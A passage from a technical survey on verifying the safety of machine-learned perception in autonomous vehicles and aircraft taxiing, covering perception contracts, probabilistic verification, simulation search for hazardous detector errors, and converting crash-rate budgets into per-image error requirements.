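Correctness and conformance together guarantee safety, because a system that starts in R can never leave it. Engineers can prove correctness with existing tools, since it concerns only the controller and the vehicle, but they can only test conformance.

Hsieh and colleagues fit simple linear functions to the network's outputs, then make the set around each fitted value as large as safety allows. The resulting sets for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn were safe by construction. In some conditions, more than 90% of the network's outputs fell within the sets, but the match was poor in other parts of the state space. Developers can use these mismatches to see where the network is likely to violate the requirements.

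*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which a learning program generates a candidate contract in the form of a decision tree. A second program checks whether the contract preserves the invariant and, if it does not, returns a counterexample for the first program to learn from. The contract must also include all the network's outputs on a set of sample images. The allowed error depends on the state. For example, it is larger for a car in the middle of its lane than for one at the edge.

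A poorly chosen invariant can produce a contract that no real network could satisfy, even when the car is in no danger. Astorga and colleagues give the example of an invariant that requires the car to move closer to the centre of the lane at every step. The car can do this easily with perfect perception, but when it is almost at the centre, even a tiny perception error can make it steer the wrong way. The solution is to apply the requirement only when the car is some distance from the centre.

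In the braking example, the invariant could be that full braking is still enough to stop the car in time. The contract would then allow the detector to miss the stopped vehicle early in the approach, but forbid a miss whenever one more step of acceleration would make a crash unavoidable. This is more precise than limiting the number of misses over the whole approach. However, the model's state would have to include the tracker's memory, and a single miss at the wrong moment would break the contract.

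Developers can check a contract while the vehicle drives, but only where they can measure the true state, such as on a test track with extra position sensors. Astorga and colleagues note that this check reveals more than checking whether the car stays in its lane. An error that does no harm on a dry road may still break the contract, because it would be dangerous on a wet one.

Contracts can also help define where a system may operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its method can find conditions, such as a low sun, in which safety may fail. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from staying within safe limits to stability, meaning that the system settles towards its intended path.

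### Correcting perception while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which the vehicle does not know while driving. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start from the network's output instead. They estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, pick the riskiest one, and have the controller act as if the vehicle were in that state. If the network reports a gap of 20 m to the car ahead but the true gap could be anything from 14 to 23 m, the controller acts on 14 m.

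They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe under three assumptions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, the estimated set must always contain the true state, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last assumption is plausible for the gap to the car ahead, since braking that is hard enough at 14 m is hard enough at 23 m. It is doubtful for steering. In one of their examples, risk is the distance from the centre of the lane, so cars near the left and right edges are equally at risk but need to steer in opposite directions.

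Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator on 54 combinations of track, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in 45 of them, including every combination with rain or fog. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45 and made those drives only 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12, the true state had at some point fallen outside the estimated set.

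A second neural network, trained on about 5,000 examples, produces the estimated sets, so the correction depends on another learned component. On new data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The proof requires 100%, so it does not guarantee this system's safety, though it does explain why the method helps. The paper appeared in September 2026 but used YOLOv8, an object detector from 2023, and the recovery rate might differ with a current detector.

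Other researchers accept that the set will sometimes miss the true state and try to limit how often. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, build sets that contain the true value with high probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a related approach to a simulation of the taxiing task, using a statistical method called conformal prediction to choose how large the sets need to be.

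### Calculating the probability of an accident

Weakest assumptions and perception contracts define what a network must do, but not how risky the system is if the network sometimes fails. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) calculate this risk in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* by replacing the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each possible estimate for each true state, measured on test images. Combining the table with models of the controller and vehicle gives the probability that the system will reach an error state.

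A single table can be misleading if the network performs much better in some conditions than in others. TaxiNet estimates the correct heading band in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a table for each condition and divide a journey into scenarios, which here are periods of 20 steps in either bright or dark conditions. They then calculate the probability of breaking a limit over two scenarios, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and pointing straight.

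| Conditions | Highest probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright conditions tenfold and understates it in the dark.

The calculation also works backward. Let b(s) be the probability of breaking a limit when the aircraft starts in state s, and x(s) the probability that it starts there. To keep the total risk at or below ε, the starting probabilities must satisfy

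Σ x(s) b(s) ≤ ε

This is a weakest precondition in Dijkstra's sense, but defined on probabilities instead of single states. An airport could use it to decide how well an aircraft must be lined up before it starts steering itself.

Often nobody knows in advance in what order the conditions will occur. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that holds at the start of a scenario and, if no limit has been broken, holds again at the end. If every scenario that starts this way has an error probability of at most ε, the chance of getting through each one is at least 1 − ε. For k scenarios in any order, the total error probability is therefore at most

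1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and dark, this provably holds with ε = 0.306. The probability is then at most 31% for one scenario, 52% for two and 84% for five. With only bright scenarios and a better starting position, ε can be 0.01, which limits the probability to about 10% for ten scenarios. The true probabilities may be much lower.

The method can also show where a system should not operate. Watson and colleagues applied it to a simulated model racing car that starts each track in a good position. The car's probability of error was at most 6.9% over four right turns but up to 33.8% over four left turns, so a designer might allow it only on clockwise tracks until its left turns improve.

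All these figures depend on two assumptions. The test images must be representative of each condition, and the probability of each estimate must depend only on the current state and condition, not on earlier errors. The second assumption matters more for backward hazard analysis. Errors often cluster, as with missed vehicles in the braking example, so the calculation could make a long run of errors look far rarer than it is. Developers could reduce this problem by adding the previous error to the state, but this would enlarge the model and require image sequences to measure the probabilities.

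Conditions may also change after testing. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by building a model of perception from sample runs, proving a safety guarantee using that model, and then checking with data from the deployment environment whether the guarantee still holds there.

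## Searching for hazardous errors in simulation

Both the hand derivation and the finite-state algorithm need a model of everything between the ML component and the vehicle's behaviour. For some systems, nobody can write a model that is both accurate and small enough to analyse. In Pylot, an open-source driving system, the object detector's output goes to a component that predicts where each obstacle will move, and then to the planner. If the predictor is also a neural network, an engineer cannot reason back through it to the detector. Instead, the engineer can run the whole system in a simulator, replace the detector's output with erroneous output, and see which errors cause accidents.

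There are too many possible errors to simulate them all. The largest search described below uses 29 parameters for each test. Even if each parameter could take only two values, simulating all of the roughly 537 million combinations at five minutes each would take around 5,100 years. A search algorithm therefore uses the results of earlier simulations to choose what to try next.

### How MLCSHE works

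In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) present MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), a method that searches for the hazard boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of driving situation and component behaviour. They argue that expert methods such as fault trees and HAZOP cannot find every hazard in ML-enabled autonomous systems, because the components interact in complex ways and the learned ones are opaque.

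MLCSHE generates the detector's output itself instead of testing an existing detector, so the results still apply after developers retrain the detector, as long as the rest of the system stays the same.

A driving situation has seven settings, including the shape of the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians. A component behaviour is everything the detector reports during one simulation, which was up to two obstacles in the experiment. Each obstacle has a type, the times when it appears and disappears, and a bounding box at each of those times. The program fills in the boxes between these two along a straight line. In early trials the algorithm chose every box separately, and the obstacles moved at random.

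The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Create ten random situations and ten random behaviours.
2. Combine them into pairs, simulate each pair, and record whether the car breaks the safety requirement.
3. Score each pair by how close it seems to be to the hazard boundary. Each situation or behaviour gets the score of the best pair it belongs to.
4. Save up to three situations and three behaviours as partners for the next round: the best of each, plus random ones that are different enough.
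5. Create new situations and behaviours by mixing and altering the better ones, pair them with the saved partners, and repeat until the simulation budget runs out.
6. Discard pairs that are too far from the boundary or too similar to each other.

MLCSHE evolves a list of 7 parameters and a list of 22 side by side, which is called cooperative co-evolution, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm would treat each pair as a single list of 29. The simulator still has to evaluate the two lists together, because failing to report a car matters only when there is a car that the vehicle could hit.

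The score allows for the fact that similar tests can end differently. Pedestrians in the simulator move at random, and a small change in one component's output can produce a large change in another's. Sharifi and colleagues therefore treat a region as unsafe if more than a chosen share of the pairs in it, p_th, break the requirement. For each pair, the algorithm takes all the similar pairs simulated so far and calculates a confidence interval, from L to U, for the share that are unsafe. The score is

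fitness = max(|U − p_th|, |L − p_th|) / max(p_th, 1 − p_th)

and lower is better. Suppose that p_th is 5%. If the unsafe share around one pair is 10%, give or take 5 points, the far end of the interval is 15% and the score is 0.10/0.95, or 0.105. If the share around another pair is 50%, give or take 10 points, the score is 0.579. The algorithm prefers the first pair. Pairs with few simulated neighbours have wide intervals and therefore score badly.

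The interval assumes that the neighbours are independent random samples. But they are the cases selected by the search, so the estimated shares may be biased.

### The experiment with Pylot

Sharifi and colleagues ran Pylot in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and required the car to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. They set p_th at 10% and compared MLCSHE with a standard genetic algorithm and with random search. They ran each method ten times, allowing 1,300 simulations per run. The experiment took more than 1,800 hours of computing.

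The table gives the average number of distinct boundary pairs found per run. Two pairs count as distinct if they differ by more than a tenth of the maximum possible distance.

| Score required | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| below 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| below 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| below 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| below 0.15 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 247.5 |
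| below 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

MLCSHE is clearly better from 0.10 upwards. At 0.03 the genetic algorithm does better, which the formula for the score helps to explain. A score below 0.03 requires the confidence interval to lie within 2.7 percentage points of 10%, and at 95% confidence that takes about 460 simulations in one neighbourhood. The genetic algorithm can collect that many because it tends to concentrate on a few regions, while MLCSHE spreads its simulations out. A score below 0.01 would take over 4,200 simulations, more than three times the total budget, so no method could have achieved it.

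The looser thresholds are easy to meet but imprecise. A pair that scores just under 0.20 may have an interval that extends to 28%, so many of the 315 pairs could be some way from the 10% boundary.

Sharifi and colleagues slightly overstate their statistical result. Using a significance level of 0.01, they report that MLCSHE significantly beat the genetic algorithm at every threshold from 0.05 upwards, with one exception. Their results contain two exceptions, both at the 0.05 threshold. The p-value was 1.00 for the distance in the table and 0.049 when pairs had to be twice as far apart. They also tuned MLCSHE's settings on two benchmark problems but took the genetic algorithm's from the literature, which may have favoured MLCSHE.

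### The cost of a single error

The risk function in Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, gives every possible perception error in every state a cost, based on what is likely to happen afterwards. To calculate it, they replace the perception system with a rough model of how often each error occurs, and combine this with the controller and a model of the vehicle's motion. The risk of error ε in state s is

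ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α(total future cost, given error ε now in state s)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is an average over the worst outcomes. It equals the ordinary average over all outcomes when α is 0 and approaches the single worst outcome as α approaches 1. A higher α gives some protection against an overly optimistic error model.

The program computes these costs backward in time. It starts with the cost at the end of an episode, such as how close two aircraft came, and works out what each error one step earlier would lead to, then two steps earlier, and so on. This is a numerical form of backward hazard analysis, and it still needs a model of the system, whereas a search like MLCSHE needs only a simulator.

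Corso and colleagues first tested the idea on a pendulum. A network estimates the pendulum's angle from camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to keep the pendulum upright. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side and the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes the right way. If the network estimates 0, the controller applies no torque and the pendulum may fall. Standard training penalises both errors equally, although the second is riskier.

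They used the risk function to improve training in two ways. One adds the risk of each error to the quantity that training minimises, so that the network's remaining errors tend to be the less harmful ones. The other collects more training images in states where errors matter most. The weight of a state is

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

The weight is the difference in outcome between the worst error and no error. If the pendulum is certain to fall whatever the controller does, the weight is close to zero, because a correct estimate would not help.

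With 10,000 noisy training images, adding the risk term raised the average time before the pendulum fell from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. With only 50 training examples, choosing them by weight raised the average from 152 steps to 500. These are the best results from several values of α, and the best value differed between the two methods. Performance fell when α was too high, probably because almost every state then looked unrecoverable.

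The second test used an aircraft that detects other aircraft with a camera and climbs or descends to avoid them. Corso and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters, each of which would end in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft did nothing. Choosing training images by weight reduced near-collisions by 33%, and adding the risk term increased the reduction to 37%. The risk term alone helped only slightly.

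The extra training images came mainly from moments when the aircraft had just enough time to get out of the way. The detector's recall, the share of aircraft it found in a separate set of test images, rose only from 38% to 39%. Its precision stayed about the same, so it was not simply reporting more aircraft. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no difference between the two detectors.

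### Turning the results into requirements

MLCSHE outputs a list of examples. One might be a particular road in the rain, with two particular obstacle tracks, where about a tenth of similar tests broke the 1.5 m rule. A requirement to avoid these 315 examples would be hard for developers to use, because the list does not cover the cases between them. An analyst would have to find a rule that fits the examples, such as a maximum time for which the detector may lose the vehicle ahead, and then test it in new simulations.

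Sharifi and colleagues mainly intended the boundary for run-time monitors, which need only detect when the system is nearing danger. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) built such a monitor differently. They trained networks to forecast how close a system would come to breaking a safety limit, using the learned component's recent outputs, the driving or taxiing situation and the system's recent safety record. The monitor acts on the pessimistic end of each forecast. It can warn of danger without an explicit boundary, but it does not give the detector's developers a target.

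The risk function is closer to a requirement. An analyst could use it to require that the detector miss no more than 1% of aircraft in states where the weight is above a set value. Developers could test this on labelled images. If the cost were 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else, and α were 0, the difference in risk between a miss and a detection would be how much that one miss raises the probability of a collision. In the aircraft experiment, the cost measured lost vertical separation, so the published values do not give this probability directly.

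Corso and colleagues assume that perception depends only on the current state, and they acknowledge that this limits their method for systems that filter estimates over time. In the braking example, the tracker keeps a track through nine consecutive misses, so the tenth is much more dangerous than the first. If the analyst added the number of consecutive misses to the state, their requirement would limit sequences of errors, as MoSAFE's does.

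### What a search can miss

A search that finds no accident does not prove that none can occur. In the Pylot experiment, MLCSHE was still finding new boundary pairs when its search budget ran out, so it had not fully mapped the boundary. The correction method of Miao and colleagues has a conditional safety proof, but neither MLCSHE nor the risk function has one.

The parameters a search uses to describe errors also limit what it can find. MLCSHE can generate a detector that loses a car once and finds it again, by using both of its obstacle tracks for the same car. It cannot generate one that loses the car three times or misses it in every other frame, although both are realistic error patterns.

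Conversely, the search may spend time on errors no real detector would make. Sharifi and colleagues argue that such cases do no harm because the system will never reach them in use. That is reasonable for a monitor, but each case still uses five minutes of simulation, and a rule fitted to them could be needlessly strict. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) addresses a similar problem with driving situations. Its method, CoCoMagic, keeps the search close to realistic situations recorded in earlier runs and learns simple rules that relate the features of a situation to the violations found. These rules would help an analyst looking for a general requirement.

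Results also depend on the simulator. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well they carry over to real vehicles. The paper's tool, FADE, uses a genetic search to find camera and laser-scanner faults, such as raindrops on a lens or a scanner knocked out of position, that make Baidu's Apollo driving system behave unsafely. It runs each situation with and without the fault, so that it counts only the violations the fault caused. The researchers reproduced more than 60% of these violations on a physical Apollo vehicle.

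Realistic images may matter less when the simulator adds errors to the detector's output. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reports an argument from research on emergency braking that photorealistic simulation may not be essential if the error model captures the main features and probabilities of perception errors. The simulator must still model brakes, tyres and traffic realistically.

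Sharifi and colleagues point out that the violations found by search are real results of running the system, whether or not engineers can explain them. The actual software also includes details that a hand-written model may leave out, such as delays in the tracker or speed controller. Search is therefore a good way to find mistakes in a model, though not to show that a requirement covers every danger.

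### Newer search methods

Recent work has tried to show which component causes a failure. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also used Pylot and CARLA, but left the real detector running and searched for driving situations in which it failed. The search favours situations where the chosen component makes large errors and the others make small ones. It found an average of 55.3 failures caused by perception alone, compared with 18.3 for the best existing method.

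Before building MoDitector, Wang and colleagues measured how often a component's errors led to a failure of the system. For perception, the average was 3%, 6% or 19%, depending on the minimum size of error they counted. This supports the basic idea of backward hazard analysis, that most component errors are harmless. But MoDitector counts a failure only if every other component worked correctly throughout, so it leaves out accidents in which two components fail together. Its results also apply only to one version of the detector, whereas MLCSHE's do not depend on the detector.

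In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed set of errors instead of searching for the worst ones. A simulated car had to cross a road on which five other vehicles had right of way. They compared 8,695 ordinary runs with 9,661 in which they altered the information passed from perception to control. Hiding a vehicle raised the odds of a collision to 5.2 times the baseline, and adding a nonexistent vehicle raised them to 2.2 times. Delaying the information by about 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

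Persistent errors were more dangerous than intermittent ones, with odds 3.9 times the baseline compared with 2.3 times. The true gap may be larger, because on average only about 18% of the "permanent" runs can have contained an error. A random draw at the start of each of these runs determined whether the error would occur at all, with a probability of between 1% and 50%.

The distance measurements are hard to reconcile with this design. In the permanent runs, the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 1.73 m less than the 8.62 m baseline. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the baseline itself. Something else seems to have differed between the two groups, so comparisons with the baseline need caution. Nascimento and colleagues also tested only one junction and a simplified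 controller.

Researchers are also using language models to guide the search. *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses a language model to propose the first set of tests and to help the search move on when it gets stuck in one region. This could reduce the number of simulations needed, but the failures found must still be turned into an error limit.

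### Narrowing the search with a model

Even a simple model can show where to search first. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that a given probability of perception failure does more harm on the open road than at an intersection when a car drives fast, and less when it drives slowly. A team with a limited budget could therefore start with fast driving on open roads. It could also rate errors using the measures in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, then simulate only those that look serious. These measures are quick because they use recorded data and don't run the planner, but they cannot show whether the planner would have compensated for an error.

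A model can also reduce the number of error sequences to simulate. For the driving software that Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested in simulation, the limit was fewer than 24 misses in 56 frames. About 8 quadrillion sequences meet that limit. If the theorem that a single interruption does the most harm also holds for this software, the analyst needs to check only unbroken runs of up to 23 misses. Each driving situation has 1,035 such runs, and simulating them all at 54 seconds each would take less than 16 hours.

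The theorem might fail for a more complicated planner, for example one that changes lanes when it loses sight of a vehicle. The analyst could then include sequences with two separate runs of misses. There are up to 395,010 of these, and simulating them all could take eight months, so a search over the start and length of each run would be useful. If the search found a crash with fewer than 24 misses, the limit would be too loose and the analyst would have to derive a new one.

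## Turning a safety budget into an error rate

A hazardous error pattern separates dangerous error sequences from harmless ones, but it does not give the detector's developers a target. In the worked example, the pattern is 19 or more misses in 150 frames. No detector will avoid this in every approach for the life of a fleet, so the analyst must decide how often it can be allowed to occur. The analyst sets this limit by dividing a safety budget, the highest acceptable rate of a dangerous event, among the parts of the system.

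### From crashes to error patterns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima split the crash rate for one hazard into three factors:

crash rate = rate of the situation × probability of the pattern in that situation × probability of harm when both occur

Field data can show how often a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The probability of harm is harder to establish because it depends on when the errors occur and how other drivers react, so the analysis sets it to 1. This is a conservative assumption that counts every hazardous pattern of errors as a crash.

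Here is an invented example. A manufacturer accepts one collision with a stationary vehicle per million hours because of missed detections, and its car approaches a stationary vehicle ten times an hour. If the probability of harm is 1, the highest acceptable probability of the pattern is

10⁻⁶ / (10 × 1) = 10⁻⁷

or one approach in ten million. If only one in ten hazardous patterns ended in a crash, the limit would rise to one in a million.

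Salay and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of harm by injecting random misses that fit the pattern into simulated drives and counting the crashes. This estimate could be far too low for a detector whose misses come in long runs, because randomly placed misses are mostly scattered and the tracker easily bridges them.

The limit of one in ten million is an average over all conditions, and the analyst can divide it further. Suppose that 5% of approaches happen in heavy rain, and that in other weather the detector produces the pattern in 2 approaches out of 100 million. The limit for rain is then

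(10⁻⁷ − 0.95 × 2 × 10⁻⁸) / 0.05 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

This is about 80 times the rate in other weather. The total stays within the budget, but people who travel in the rain bear most of the risk, so a manufacturer may also want a cap for each condition.

Salay and colleagues point out that much of the data on conditions already exists. Weather bureaus record rainfall, and sales statistics show which vehicle colours and shapes are common. However, the analyst needs the frequency of a condition within the situation, which may differ from its general frequency. Poor visibility from rain, for example, is more common on slippery roads than on roads in general.

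### Where the budget comes from

Someone has to choose the acceptable crash rate for the whole vehicle, usually by comparison with human drivers. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) propose in *MTBF Model for AVs* that automated vehicles should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. They calculate the human rate for German motorways from 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about one such accident every 130,000 hours of driving.

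Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, accept either human performance or an existing system without machine learning as the reference for the safety target. They use guide words and fault trees to divide that target among the system's parts. They call this the most practical solution for now and doubt that a general one exists yet.

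Salay and colleagues treat the whole-vehicle figure as a "risk budget" and give each hazardous pattern a share. The shares, plus an allowance for situations the analyst overlooked, must add up to no more than the total. They suggest basing that allowance on the 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes that the US catalogue of crash types mentioned earlier does not cover.

The analyst can also apply the same formulas in reverse, using the detector's measured error rates to calculate an upper estimate of the crash rate and to find which hazards and conditions contribute most to it. A developer can then move part of the budget from a hazard the detector handles well to one it handles badly, provided the total does not grow.

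Each level of severity needs its own budget. In the worked example, a manufacturer might accept 19 or more misses once per million approaches, but enough misses to cause life-threatening injuries only once per 100 million approaches.

### The aircraft example in numbers

Pai extends the calculation from a limit on whole sequences to a limit on errors in single images. In the aircraft system described earlier, pilots are supposed to see the "No Entry" signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes a missing warning as a minor failure. The US aviation regulator's guidance allows such failures a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

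In their fault tree, Dmitriev and colleagues allot a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to failures of sign detection. They assume that an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or two unconfirmed signs in 10,000.

Because the confirmation logic needs at least six detections in 12 images, a sign goes unconfirmed if the network misses it in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

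P(unconfirmed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to place i misses among 12 images. For a miss rate of 10%, any particular arrangement of seven misses and five detections has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 6 in 100 million. There are 792 such arrangements, which together contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Sequences with eight or more misses raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

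| Miss rate per image | Probability that a sign goes unconfirmed | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1/400 |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/4 |
| 12.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | equal |
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 20 times |

Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which leaves some margin below the 12.4% at which the budget runs out.

A system that is allowed to fail on only two in 10,000 signs can use a network that misses one image in ten, because a failure takes at least seven misses. The probability of failure therefore falls roughly with the seventh power of the miss rate. Halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% makes unconfirmed signs 100 times rarer, and a budget 100 times stricter would lower the miss-rate limit only from 12.4% to about 6%.

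The permitted miss rate also depends on the formula. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, required only five detections, and arrived at 19%. Under the binomial formula, five required detections and a 19% miss rate leave about 4 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, twice the budget.

### When misses cluster

All these figures assume that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. That assumption is doubtful because the images come so close together. The system must detect a sign within 85 m. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the pilot's three-second reaction takes up 46 m and braking another 20 m, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. If dirt on the sign or low sun makes the network miss the sign in the first image, it will probably miss it in the last.

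Suppose, for example, that 5% of signs are hard to recognise and the network misses these signs in 90% of the images that show them.

| Signs | Share of signs | Images missed | Signs unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 5.8% | about 1 in 750,000 |
| Hard | 5% | 90% | 99.9% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 5% |

The network meets the 10% requirement exactly, yet 5% of signs go unconfirmed. That is 250 times the budget and 1,000 times what the formula predicts for a 10% miss rate. The system would stay within the budget only if no more than about one sign in 5,000 were this hard.

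Pai acknowledges the correlation but defends the assumption in two ways. One argument is that the formula only sets the requirements and does not test whether the component meets them. This argument works as long as the tests include the requirement on unconfirmed signs. The network in the invented case would pass the test on single images but fail the one on unconfirmed signs.

Pai also argues that a network that misses at random falls between one that is always right and one that is consistently wrong. Pai concludes that requirements based on random misses describe the worst tolerable behaviour, and that any network that meets them will meet the budget. This argument is not convincing for the per-image limit, because the invented network stays within that limit and still exceeds the budget. The 10% figure is a useful design target, but it cannot replace a requirement on sequences.

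Such a requirement would read:

*In fewer than 2 in 10,000 encounters with a sign, the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images.*

This is equivalent to Pai's limit on unconfirmed signs, and it holds however the misses are distributed. MoSAFE's limit on 24 or more misses in 56 frames has the same form, but testing such a limit takes far more data.

Another of Pai's requirements is almost a test for hard signs. It caps the share of missed images in a group of 12 at 18.7%, the average under the formula plus one standard deviation. A hard sign would far exceed that cap. But even with independent misses, a network with a 10% miss rate would exceed it for about 11% of signs, so the requirement also needs a limit on the share of signs that may exceed the cap.

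### Working without the independence assumption

An analyst who does not know how errors are related can assume the worst case. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) does this for a simplified car that brakes to a stop as soon as it detects a close enough obstacle in a single frame. The car crashes only if it misses the obstacle in every frame before the last safe braking point.

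Their example budget is one collision per 100,000 km. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 km, the car may miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. With five frames per obstacle and independent misses, a miss rate of 25% per frame would be enough, because 0.25⁵ is just under 0.001. But in the worst case, a car that misses an obstacle in one frame misses it in all of them, so the extra frames do not help. The miss rate then has to be below 0.1% in at least one of the frames, such as the closest.

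Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case when arguing that a car is safe, and independent errors when arguing that it is unsafe. Independence is the most favourable assumption they consider realistic, so if the car still exceeds the budget, the problem is the car rather than a pessimistic calculation. If the car meets the budget under independence but not in the worst case, the analyst has to find out how the errors are actually related.

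The same reasoning gives a worst-case limit for Pai's system. If the network misses a fraction p of images, it makes 12p misses per sign on average. The most harmful arrangement puts exactly seven misses on each affected sign and none on the others, so at most 12p/7 of the signs can go unconfirmed. Keeping that fraction below 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires a miss rate below about 0.012%. The limit per image could therefore be anywhere from 0.012% to 12.4%, depending on how the misses cluster.

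Salay and colleagues let the formula vary with the cause of the errors. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by a particular car's reflective surface, because the surface is still there in the next frame. The analyst can use the lenient formula for the first kind of error and a stricter one for the second. This improves on a single average, but it can fail if a condition contains an unnoticed group of hard cases. In rain, for instance, heavy spray behind a lorry may hide the lorry for many frames in a row.

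Some simulation evidence supports the emphasis on long gaps. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests in which an automated vehicle followed another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose as the detection rate increased to about 75%, then stayed flat. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

### Mean time between failures

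Oboril and colleagues link perception errors to crashes without modelling sequences at all. They multiply the hourly rate of each kind of error by the probability that the car is in a situation where that error causes a crash:

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂

Here λ₁ is the rate of errors that make a scene look more dangerous than it is, such as false alarms, and λ₂ is the rate of errors that make it look safer, such as misses. The terms p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the matching traffic situations. The mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a crash, is 1/λ.

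They apply this to misses on motorways, using 150 hours of drone recordings of German traffic. A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking or if the car would reach it in less than five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

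The car spends 19.9% of its driving time in dangerous situations. (The paper prints 17.6% at one point, but its results use the correct figure.) About one severe miss in five would therefore cause a crash. To reach a million hours between severe crashes, the car may have at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one every 200,000 hours.

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation forward for PointPillars, a published detector for laser scans. In 1.4 hours of recordings, they found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. That is about 12 missed frames per hour (the paper mistakenly prints "per second"), and the resulting MTBF is 25 minutes. They stress that this is an academic detector working alone and a real car would combine several sensors. They also made pessimistic assumptions, including that every missed vehicle was standing still.

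Oboril and colleagues treat each missed frame as a separate error, which has a large effect on the result. If they had counted the three misses as three errors, the MTBF would have been about 2.3 hours. Neither method takes into account how long each miss lasted. They acknowledge this, noting that one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames give the same error rate. With the nine-frame tracker described earlier, the 100 short misses would do no harm if they were well separated, while the long one would leave the car without the obstacle's position for 491 frames. They plan to add duration to the model.

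One remedy is to count hazardous error patterns instead of missed frames. Then λ₂ would be the rate of error sequences long enough to cause a crash, and the formula would closely resemble MoSAFE's chain. The formula would still assume that errors and dangerous situations are independent. In heavy rain, drivers may brake more often just when the detector misses more vehicles, so the analyst should do the calculation separately for wet and dry driving.

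### Leaving room for the planner

The detector cannot have the whole safety budget, because a car can also crash after detecting everything correctly. Oboril and colleagues leave out planning errors, arguing that a formal set of safety rules can catch them. Later work by a team including two of the same researchers suggests that planning needs a share of the budget.

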